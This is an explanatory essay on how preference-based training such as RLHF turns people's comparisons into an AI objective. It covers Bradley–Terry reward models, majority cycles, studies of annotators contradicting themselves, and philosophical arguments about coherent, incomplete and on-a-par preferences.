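# Training AI systems on public preferences when people disagree with each other and with themselves

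## How do people's answers become an AI system's objective?

In preference-based training, developers ask people how an AI system should behave and turn the answers into an objective, a quantity that training increases. Developers use it mostly on language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT. These programs go through two broad phases of training. Pre-training on very large collections of text produces a program that continues documents, with any biases the training text contains. Post-training turns that program into a conversational assistant. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that most post-training methods rely on human feedback.

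A respondent is anyone whose answers shape the system. An annotator is a respondent whom a developer pays to compare or rate the system's outputs. Developers ask respondents instead of just writing rules because nobody can write down the full range of desirable behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that people are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it. However, people do not all agree on which behaviour is acceptable.

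### One set of answers, four stages

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired, has trouble concentrating and asks an assistant why. One reply lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumour as possible causes. Another advises the user to see a doctor and promises that the doctor will quickly make things better. Suppose a developer shows these two replies to ten people, and six choose the second.

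Collecting the ten answers is called elicitation. It covers everything about how the developer asks, including the wording, the answer options and the number of sessions. The developer has already decided a good deal by this stage, since nobody could vote for a third reply or object to both.

Aggregation is any procedure that turns the ten answers into one result. The developer might store the split of six to four, or only the fact that the second reply won. If the developer stores only the win, the four dissenting answers are lost, and no later stage can recover them. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) that aggregation in AI development usually happens implicitly, or not at all.

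The developer must then generalise from the ten answers, because users will send a vast number of prompts that nobody judged. Halpern and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generalisation: from judged responses to unseen ones, from the collected prompts to other prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population of users. The third is partly political, because a small group of people comes to represent everyone else.

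The last stage is policy training. The policy is the model treated as a set of probabilities over possible responses to each prompt. Training shifts those probabilities towards responses that score higher under the learned objective. Someone who later asks about a persistent headache may get a reassuring suggestion to see a doctor instead of a list of diseases, partly because of answers given by six people who never saw that question.

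Many decisions fall outside these stages. Bachmann and colleagues trace collective decisions back to whether anyone should build an AI system for a given use at all, and note that a few people typically make the consequential choices.

### What developers ask for

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that a feedback format must be natural for people to use, informative about their values, and suitable for training. Sorting responses alphabetically would be natural and easy to train on, but it would reveal nothing about anyone's values. An open comment box is natural and informative, but its contents were hard to train on, at least in 2024.

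The standard format is the pairwise comparison, in which a person chooses the better of two options. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, describe an early interface at the AI company Anthropic that showed people two responses and typically asked them to pick the more helpful and honest one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the format is appealing because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Some developers offer a finer scale, for instance eight steps from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but they still tend to reduce the result to a win or loss before training, which discards the strength of the preference. A comparison is also only relative, so the winning response may be wrong if the losing one is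 worse.

With ratings, people score one response at a time, say from 1 to 5. Developers often convert these scores into comparisons by pairing a response that scored high with one that scored lower. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports an experiment that collected ratings and rankings of the same responses independently, and the two formats disagreed in 58% of the human comparisons. The conflicting cases involved responses that people perceived as closer to each other, which makes the figure less worrying, but the format still partly determines which response is preferred.

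People can also vote on statements instead of judging outputs. They approve or reject a sentence such as "The assistant should refer medical questions to a doctor". Conitzer and colleagues list approval votes among the possible formats and guiding principles among the things that people could judge. One vote on a statement covers many cases, but it leaves open what the statement requires in each one.

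In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles and language models do most of the annotating. Conitzer and colleagues describe two uses of the list. First, the model repeatedly revises its own answer using a principle drawn from the list. Second, a feedback model receives a prompt, some of the principles and two answers, and the probability it gives to each answer becomes training data. The principles are therefore also turned into pairwise comparisons, but a language model makes them instead of a human annotator. Buyl and colleagues point out that drawing principles at random does not settle which one should prevail when two conflict. They also mention a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, that takes the principles from users instead of the developer.

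### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most of these inputs can feed reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert sets out the basic recipe in three steps:

1. Developers train the pre-trained model on example questions and answers until it follows instructions.
2. They collect human comparisons of responses and use them to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each response to a prompt a single score.
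3. They let the instruction-following model write responses to many prompts, score the responses with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

The second step needs a bridge between scores, which nobody observes, and choices, which annotators do make. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

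P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In the earlier example of ten people and two medical replies, if nothing else constrains the scores, the best fit puts the second reply about 0.4 points ahead, because a lead of that size corresponds to a 60% chance of being chosen.

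The formula gives each response a single score that is the same for everybody. Halpern and colleagues point out that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting answers as noisy observations of a common truth. If 60% of answers favour the second reply, everyone might lean slightly towards it and choose the first on four days out of ten, or six people in ten might always choose the second and the other four never would. Both populations produce the same score gap. An even split produces equal scores, so a question that bitterly divides people gets the same result as one nobody cares about.

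Defenders of the model can reply that nobody has to take it literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process and denies that it commits anyone to the view that human values are a single number. This seems right for many everyday comparisons, where one response is plainly better and the remaining disagreement is mostly due to mistakes. The defence is weaker for contested prompts, because training uses the single number even if everyone regards it as an approximation.

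The third step can enlarge small differences. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one, and a setting, β, controls how much weight the score gets relative to that penalty. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(β × score) and then rescales. If the two medical replies start out equally likely, then with β at 1 the policy gives them in the same proportion as the vote, six to four. With β at 10, the second reply becomes nearly 58 times as likely as the first. The policy then rarely gives the reply that the four dissenters preferred, although no one decided that a 60% majority should determine nearly every answer.

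Of the three steps, fitting the reward model is the one that aggregates people's answers, though none is labelled "aggregation". Under idealised conditions, the reward model ranks responses just as a classical voting rule would. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but Lambert describes it as solving the same optimisation problem.

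Lambert describes RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside training on example answers and a newer method that rewards answers that can be checked automatically, as in mathematics. Answers to contested questions can't be checked this way, so models learn to handle them largely through preference training. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about the process, so it is hard for outsiders to establish how companies handle these questions.

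### Five kinds of conflict

When six people give one answer to a question and four give another, this is between-person disagreement. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. These two could agree about the replies while disagreeing about what the word means.

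A person can also give conflicting answers over time. Researchers can detect this only by asking the same person the same question again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) did this by asking participants across ten separate sessions which patient should receive a kidney. People contradict themselves often enough for this to matter, but researchers usually ask only once, according to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). They therefore cannot tell whether an answer reflects a settled view or a passing one.

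A person's answers can conflict when the wording of a question changes, even if no time has passed. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic finding that people choose differently when they read of a "90% survival rate" than when they read of a "10% mortality rate", although the two phrases give the same information. They also cite people who choose one option over another in a direct comparison, then rate the rejected option higher. These conflicts and conflicts over time are both forms of within-person inconsistency.

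One person's values can conflict without the person being inconsistent. An annotator may want the tired user to hear the truth and also want to spare them needless fear, but one short reply may not do both fully. Askell and colleagues, who used "helpful, honest, and harmless" as their criteria, acknowledged that the best behaviour involves a compromise between them, most obviously when a user wants help with something that would hurt others. A pairwise label records which reply the annotator chose, but not what they gave up by choosing it.

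Finally, a person's principles can conflict with their verdicts on cases. Someone may endorse the rule that an assistant should always be accurate and still pick the reply with the overconfident promise about the doctor. A developer can see this conflict only by collecting both principles and comparisons. Even then, it is not obvious which to believe, because the rule may have been too crude or the choice careless. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles never determine their own application, so applying them always takes some judgment. Philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for working back and forth between principles and judgments until they fit, and *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) stresses that either may have to be revised.

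In a single dataset of comparisons, answers from all these situations look alike, with one label favouring A and another favouring B. The Bradley–Terry model also treats them alike, by shrinking the gap between the two scores. But the sensible responses differ. An ambiguous question needs rewriting, and a change of mind may be a reason to ask again, but neither step will resolve a disagreement between people who firmly hold opposed views.

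### A conflict that belongs to nobody

A group's preferences can also look inconsistent even when each member's preferences are consistent. For example, one hundred people might rank three responses, A, B and C, to a contested prompt.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A | B | C |
| 33 | B | C | A |
| 32 | C | A | B |

In pairwise comparisons, A beats B with 67% of the people, since the first and third groups both place it higher. B beats C with 68%, and C beats A with 65%. This is a majority cycle, in which no option beats all the others. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* likens the pattern to rock-paper-scissors. Whichever response the developer picks, roughly two thirds of the people would have preferred the same alternative.

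When majority preferences form a cycle, the outcome depends on the voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues construct a small electorate with such a cycle and apply three well-known voting rules to the same ballots. Each rule ranks a different option first.

A reward model that gives each option a single score cannot agree with every majority, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. Each of the hundred people has a clear and consistent ranking, but a developer who saw only the pooled comparisons might blame the cycle on careless annotators. The cycle would remain if the developer asked everyone again and got the same answers.

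## How often do people contradict themselves?

Real respondents, unlike the hundred people in that majority cycle, do not always give the same answers when asked again. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions across separate interviews. On several issues the earlier answers poorly predicted the later ones, which suggested that many respondents had no stable opinion to report. Survey researchers call an answer from such a person a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this literature to AI training, note that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

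People can also contradict themselves in a single sitting by choosing one option and then rating the rejected one higher. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described these preference reversals in people who chose one gamble but bid more for the other.

Neither finding shows how often people contradict themselves on the kinds of questions an AI developer might ask. Measuring that requires asking the same people the same question several times.

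### Repeated choices between patients

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* reports two studies that asked people the same moral questions repeatedly. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for the other, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session, once per session in the smaller study and twice in the larger one. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their features to make repeats harder to recognise.

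One of the repeated pairs compared an underweight patient with an obese one. The underweight patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years and would be able to work 20 hours a week. The obese patient would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependents, had waited three years and would be able to work 40 hours. The choices split 53% to 47%.

The researchers measured stability as the share of a participant's answers to a repeated pair that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who chose the same patient in 8 of 10 presentations was 80% stable. In the larger study, average stability was at least 99% on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% on the three contested pairs. In the smaller study, only one pair divided participants as much as the researchers had intended, and stability on that pair was about 90%. According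 to the paper's abstract, people changed their answers to controversial cases 10–18% of the time, but the averages for individual pairs imply a range of only about 10–14%.

These percentages count departures from a person's usual answer, which is different from the chance that two of the person's answers conflict. If someone is 80% stable over ten presentations, two answers picked at random from the ten will conflict 36% of the time. A person who tossed a coin at each of 20 presentations would score about 59% on average, rather than 50%, because whichever patient they chose more often would count as their usual choice. A score of 86% is therefore roughly two thirds of the way from coin-tossing to perfect consistency.

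People also varied widely around these averages. On the contested pairs, individual stability ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 people analysed in the larger study never changed an answer to any repeated pair. The researchers excluded anyone who had answered fewer than half of the questions, which removed 30 of the 82 recruits in the larger study and 11 of the 30 in the smaller one. If people who drop out are also less careful, the true rates of self-contradiction are higher, but the data can't show whether this is the case.

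The results are at least in line with earlier work on sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save more. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* cites a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8–20% of participants reversed their judgment.

### Close calls

Accidental clicks probably explain little of the inconsistency. In the larger study, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials on any repeated pair. Haste doesn't seem to explain much either. On all three contested pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6.

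The number of differences between the patients also didn't determine how consistently people answered. In one of the pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, the patients differed in all five features, as they did in the contested pairs, yet people repeated their answer 99% of the time.

A better explanation is that people waver when the two patients seem about equally deserving. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices to estimate how much weight the person put on each feature, then used those weights to score each patient. Answers to the contested pairs tended to be less stable when the two patients' scores were closer (a rank correlation of 0.54). This test is partly circular, because the data used to fit the model included the repeated pairs. Someone who kept changing their mind about a pair would have pulled its two scores together.

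*Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger study by some of the same researchers, avoids the problem by estimating each person's weights only from pairs that did not repeat. The association with difficulty remained. People who took more features into account were also less stable.

Developers learn most from close calls, but people are also most likely to reverse these choices a week later. A choice between patients with opposing advantages shows much more about how a person trades off features than a choice in which one patient is better on nearly every feature.

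### Changing an answer and changing a rule

In the larger study, researchers invited 1,410 participants to up to five sessions and analysed data from the 404 who gave valid responses in at least three. Each session again had 60 comparisons, now with eight features per patient, and six of them appeared twice in every session. Some of these six had seven features favouring one patient and one favouring the other, while the hardest had four favouring each. People departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

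The researchers call this measure response stability, and it has the same definition as in the earlier studies. They added a second measure, model stability, to detect changes in how a person decides. For each participant they fitted a separate statistical model to each session's 60 answers. They then gave two sessions' models the same 10,000 random pairs of patients and counted how often the predictions matched. Since two unrelated models would match on many pairs by luck, the measure corrects for chance:

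model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.6. A value of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). Some of the disagreement between sessions must also come from the fitting itself, since 60 answers aren't enough to determine a person's rule exactly. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* reports a simulation in which participants applied a fixed rule without error. Models fitted to different sessions of these simulated answers agreed only 89% of the time, compared with 80% for real participants in the larger of the two studies. Models of two different people agreed 73% of the time.

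The gap of 9 points between real and simulated participants suggests that something about people's decisions varied from session to session. It is better evidence of this than the comparison of agreement within and between people, in which people seem to agree with themselves scarcely more than they agree with strangers. That comparison is unfair because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models compared within a person used single sessions and so were noisier.

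What varied was not the same for everyone. *Moral Change or Noise?* divides its participants at the median of each measure and describes two main mechanisms of change:

- **Simpler decision rules.** Some people came to rely more on the feature they cared about most and less on the others. This happened mainly among people whose answers to the repeated comparisons were steady.
- **Random variation.** The 153 people who scored low on both measures kept using many features, but the weight they gave to each one moved around between sessions.

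Another 55 people often changed their answers, but their fitted models stayed fairly steady. We would expect this pattern from people who apply the same rule throughout but face many close calls.

The evidence for the second mechanism is less direct than it sounds. The paper reports that these participants' weights shifted more and more over the sessions, but the measure is a running total of changes, so it can only go up. The total's high level is more informative than its rise. These participants also decided faster than the 55 who changed their answers but not their rules, which fits a more haphazard process. The groups come from splitting the sample at the median, so "unstable" only means less stable than the other half of the participants.

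People who chose consistently could still give an inaccurate account of what influenced their choices. Participants who attended all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings matched the choices least well among the participants with the most stable answers, who said that more features mattered than their choices reflected. The difference between groups was only borderline significant.

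### What instability does to predictions

To build a system that decides as people would, a developer has to predict their choices, and this was harder for people whose preferences were unstable. When the researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of a person's answers and tested it on the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The researchers also trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on answers pooled from all participants. Its error rate differed by only 5 points between the same two groups, but it made more errors than the individual networks did for every group.

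If a person randomly departs from their usual answer 15% of the time, even a system that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong about 15% of the time, but that error rate won't grow. For the people who were unstable on both measures, though, models trained on one session usually did worse the further ahead they had to predict. The rise in error was clear for three of the four training sessions. At least some of these people therefore seem to have gradually changed how they decided, so a system trained on their first session would become less accurate over time.

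Both papers rely on laypeople's hypothetical choices about which patient should get a kidney, and neither followed people for much more than two weeks. Doctors may or may not be more consistent. Rating a chatbot's reply is also a different task from choosing between two patients, so these rates may not hold for the data that developers use for RLHF.

### Conflicting ratings in feedback datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of language-model replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Few feedback datasets include two ratings of the same item by the same annotator, so the researchers looked for similar items instead. They turned texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and selected pairs that the same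 annotator had rated and whose similarity was above a threshold. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two ratings were at least 15 points apart.

By this test, 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. One PRISM annotator saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

However, the overall rates don't measure contradiction well. In PRISM, nearly all of the 136 conflicting pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies, and only 44 matched in prompt, reply and model. In the remaining cases the annotator was often rating a different reply, which can justify a different score. The 44 exact repeats are real contradictions, with an average gap of 35 points, but they don't give a rate because the researchers examined only conflicting pairs.

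The PRISM figure of 19.9% also depends heavily on the counting method. In an appendix to the paper, the same similarity threshold yields 43,933 similar pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The difference may arise because the larger count matches prompts without requiring similar replies. At most one of these percentages can be the rate at which people contradict themselves about the same thing.

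The PluriHarms figure has a more serious problem. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and one researcher judged that only three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words. In each of the other four, the researcher judged one prompt to be more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of animal abuse. An annotator who noticed this and rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher was doing the job properly, but the 35.7% figure includes those ratings as inconsistent. The paper's breakdown implies that 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases are of this kind.

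The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test, and in these the ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of observations and by more than 30 in 17%. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in only 5% of cases for two questions about the education of executives at the bank Goldman Sachs, but in 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator rated the reactor requests 100 and 0. But the average ratings of those two requests also differed by 15 points, so many annotators may have seen a substantive difference that the researcher did not. A follow-up survey with new participants adds little evidence because it had only 15 people, about two of whom gave clearly different ratings to equivalent prompts.

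### Do inconsistent annotators change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people's contradictions don't cancel out when a developer pools many answers, as random contradictions largely would. Their evidence is that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half.

This result uses a different definition of inconsistency, one that doesn't involve repeated questions. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much an annotator's ratings varied within a theme compared with random selections of that annotator's ratings. High variation counted as inconsistency. But prompts about privacy are not all equally harmful, so an annotator who separates the harmless ones from the serious ones may look less consistent than one who rates them all as dangerous. The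 gap may therefore partly reflect how strict annotators are, and it would be risky to assume that the stricter group is more reliable.

The same doubt applies to the paper's most prominent result, that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and labelled it harmful or harmless by majority, with 50 points as the dividing line. They then compared draws from all annotators with draws from the more consistent half. The appendix lists 17 prompts whose label flipped. It also lists 11 that flipped when the researchers drew only from the less consistent half, so dropping either half changes some labels. The paper doesn't report a comparison with randomly chosen halves, which would show how many flips come from inconsistency and how many from having fewer annotators to draw from.

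Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retrain a reward model on the filtered ratings, so it is unknown whether a system trained on them would behave differently or better. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't avoid the problem by choosing different kinds of people.

Developers can measure fairly cheaply how often annotators contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items between each original and its repeat so that annotators don't just remember their first answer. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. These repeats would expose annotators who answer at random, but they wouldn't distinguish a person with no opinion from one who forms a new opinion each time.

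## When is a contradiction a mistake, and when is it part of what someone thinks?

To separate people with no opinion from people who form one as they answer, Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types.

| Type of answer | Where it comes from | Main sign | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers to complete the task | Scores for the same item swing widely over time, on content that gives little basis for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
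| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference while answering, from whatever considerations are salient | Scores change when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator is confused or inattentive, or the task is badly designed | Scores depend on the order of presentation, or make no sense | Fix the task or screen annotators |
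| Genuine preference | The annotator holds a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully formed one | Scores hold steady over time and across wordings, fit related answers and predict behaviour | Train on it |

Most of these signs come from asking the same thing under conditions that shouldn't affect the answer. Temporal consistency, for example, is the share of repeated questions that a person answers the same way both times. If each question has two options, answering by coin toss would produce a share of about 50%.

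Ghafouri and colleagues applied the scheme to the 44 exact repeats in PRISM that had received conflicting scores. They classified 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, including the greeting that one person scored 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 (32%) were constructed preferences. In one of these, the model declined to take a side on whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the same annotator scored its reply 87 and 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind. Four (9%) were artifacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's question and that the same annotator scored 1 elsewhere. The last case (2%) was a genuine but unsettled preference about whether a model should agree with a political statement.

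All 44 cases fail the same consistency test, and the average gap was similar for non-attitudes (36.5 points) and constructed preferences (33.1 points), so the scores contributed little to the classification. The researchers separated the two groups mainly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They treat this pattern as support for their scheme, but it follows almost directly from how they classified the cases.

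Converse found that many people apparently had no opinion on political issues where they plainly could have had one. The content rule would probably count these non-attitudes as constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that non-attitudes and constructed preferences can produce identical behaviour and that their labels are interpretations. The percentages cover only contradictory answers.

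### Consistent answers to different questions

Some people pass every consistency check and still don't answer the question the developer meant to ask. Two annotators who read "helpful" in different senses can each give steady scores that reflect a genuine preference, but they are scoring different qualities. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance, which means that the same question measures different things in different people.

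Repeating questions can't reveal that annotators understand the criteria differently, because each person's understanding stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or using statistical tests to compare how different groups respond to the same item. If two groups understand the criteria the same way and still disagree, it may make sense to give them different models instead of rewriting the instructions.

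### Would a better noise model be enough?

Statisticians could object that this doesn't require a new scheme, since a developer can add a reliability parameter for each annotator and another parameter for each item to the Bradley–Terry model, then use the data to determine how much weight each answer gets. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but argue that the four types shouldn't be treated as points on a single scale of noisiness because they call for different actions. A non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference contains some as long as the framing stays fixed. They add that inconsistent annotators tend to give lower harm ratings, a pattern that standard noise models handle badly.

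The point about harm ratings is weak. There are doubts about how the researchers measured inconsistency, and a model with a leniency parameter for each annotator could account for someone who consistently rates harm higher or lower. The point about different actions is stronger, although it is more about the data than the model. Someone who tosses a coin and someone who is deeply torn may both choose A half the time. A model can include a category for people who answer at random, but their choices alone are not enough to determine who belongs in it.

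The standard treatment is defensible for many constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a developer can reasonably train on, but only if the contexts vary in ways that matter to the choice. If the person's answer depends on which reply appeared first, the 75% partly reflects the order in which the replies were shown.

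### Must a rational person's preferences be coherent?

These checks treat coherence as a sign that a preference is real. Decision theorists have long debated the stronger claim that rational preferences must be coherent. The best-known argument for it is the money pump, which Gustafsson develops in detail in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She owns A, and a trader offers her C for it, then B for C, and finally A for B plus a small fee. She likes each trade, but she ends up paying a fee to get back A, which she already owned.

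This simple version fails if she knows which trades are coming. She can see that taking B will lead her to pay for A, and she would rather have C than A minus the fee, so she stops at C and loses nothing.

Gustafsson's improved version puts the fee first. The trader offers to go away and leave her with A if she pays a small fee. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A, and if she refuses that too, C for A. Working backwards, she sees that she would take C at the last offer, so the middle offer is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. Her first choice is therefore between B and A minus the fee. She prefers A to B by enough to cover a small fee, so she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

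The argument that her preferences are irrational has six premises:

1. She predicts her later choices by reasoning back from the end, at least at points she can reach without choosing irrationally.
2. If she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it after some small loss.
3. Only the options still open to her bear on what she should choose now.
4. Someone could actually face this series of offers.
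5. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
6. If a set of preferences would force someone to choose irrationally in any possible situation, it is irrational in every situation.

Someone who rejects the third premise can say that she should resolve at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to the plan. But she would then have to turn down C at the end while preferring it to A. The sixth premise is also open to doubt, because few people will ever meet such a trader. Gustafsson says that this doesn't matter, since he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are costly in practice. Thornley stresses in *There are no coherence theorems* that conclusions like this one are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false.

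Even if every premise is true, the argument covers only some of the evidence on inconsistency. It assumes that the person's preferences stay the same throughout the trades, so it does not apply to someone who favours one kidney patient on Monday and the other on Thursday.

### Why gaps are harder to exploit

Preferences can also be incomplete. Someone may prefer neither A nor B without being indifferent between them. If she is indifferent, any small improvement to A should make her prefer it, but if her preferences are incomplete, she may still prefer neither after a small change to either option.

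Suppose she owns A, has a gap between A and B, and would still have one between B and A minus a small fee. The trader offers to swap A for a choice between B and A minus the fee. She may accept, since B is no worse than A, and then choose A minus the fee, since it is no worse than B. She has again paid for what she already had. This time, though, nothing forced her to, because she could just as reasonably have chosen B and simply swapped one item for another.

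She can also protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, a rule that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) credits to Thornley. After giving up A, she would refuse A minus the fee and take B.

Gustafsson replies with a longer series of offers in which the person pays a small fee immediately, because refusing could lead her to pay a larger one later. This argument needs ten premises instead of six. One is that an irrational sequence of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. Another is that only the options still open matter, which contradicts the protective rule. Gustafsson thinks that once the person has given up A, it is a sunk cost and should not affect her next choice.

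Following the rule is much less demanding for her than refusing every offer is for someone with cyclic preferences. She uses the past to choose only when she prefers neither option, so she never acts against a preference. The case against gaps is therefore considerably weaker than the case against cycles.

Many theorists never accepted that rational preferences must be complete. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Leonard Savage and Robert Aumann, two founders of modern decision theory, among those who argued against it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a weaker standard, which allows gaps in someone's preferences as long as they could be filled without creating a contradiction.

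However, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, over a rich enough range of options, accepting gaps in a person's preferences brings two plausible principles into conflict. One is that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which of them a person prefers. The other is that a person should prefer one gamble to another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second.

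Gaps in a person's preferences also make pairwise comparisons harder to interpret. Imagine an annotator who cannot rank a blunt medical reply against a reassuring one, even after someone corrects a spelling mistake in the blunt reply. Forced to choose, she might pick the reassuring reply over the corrected blunt one, and later pick the uncorrected blunt reply over the reassuring one. She would also pick the corrected blunt reply over the uncorrected one, so her three choices would form a cycle even though her preferences contain none. The cycle arises because she couldn't answer "neither", so a developer would be wrong to discard her answers as irrational.

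### Better, worse, equal or something else

The spelling mistake is a version of the small-improvement argument, which philosophers often illustrate with careers. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), someone compares a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist and reasonably doesn't want to judge either at least as preferable as the other. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice, but many people still wouldn't prefer it. The conclusion is that neither career is better and that they aren't equal either.

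One response is that the careers are incomparable, so no positive comparison between them holds. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues instead, in *The possibility of parity* (2002), that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

She argues for comparability with a chain of small steps. Mozart was clearly a greater artist than some terrible sculptor, so those two are comparable. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could lead from that sculptor to Michelangelo. If a small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. If neither is greater and they aren't equal, some fourth relation must hold between them.

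Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap but removing enough grains does. "Is comparable with" may be vague in the same way as "heap", in which case many harmless-looking steps can lead to a false conclusion. If the phrase has a sharp boundary instead, anyone who thinks the two artists are incomparable can say that one of the steps crosses it. The objection is serious because the chain was supposed to persuade those people.

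Vagueness may also undermine the first stage of the argument. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the test can't distinguish truly incomparable options from those for which it is indeterminate whether "better than" applies. Chang replies that the hardest cases are not borderline cases of a vague word, and philosophers have not settled the dispute.

What a developer could gain by asking again depends on why a respondent hesitates. If she doesn't yet know which reply is better, more information or time may help. If the replies are on a par, more thought will not produce a ranking, and her choice may be reasonable without showing that she thinks one is better. Chang also argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that giving each option a range of values instead of a single number cannot represent parity.

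People can have clear preferences even when their values conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes "trumping", in which any amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of another. A respondent who treats honesty this way may accept no amount of kindness in exchange for less honesty, but can still give a clear answer whenever the two conflict.

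### When someone changes their mind

When a respondent gives two different answers, a developer has to decide which to use, if either. *Moral Change or Noise?* distinguishes legitimate changes, which come from experience and reflection, from arbitrary ones, which come from causes such as fatigue and lapses of attention. If someone lowers their score for a medical reply after learning that one of its claims is false, the later score deserves more weight because it rests on better information. It deserves no extra weight if the score fell because this was the fiftieth reply of the evening, or because the person had read a worse reply just before giving the first score.

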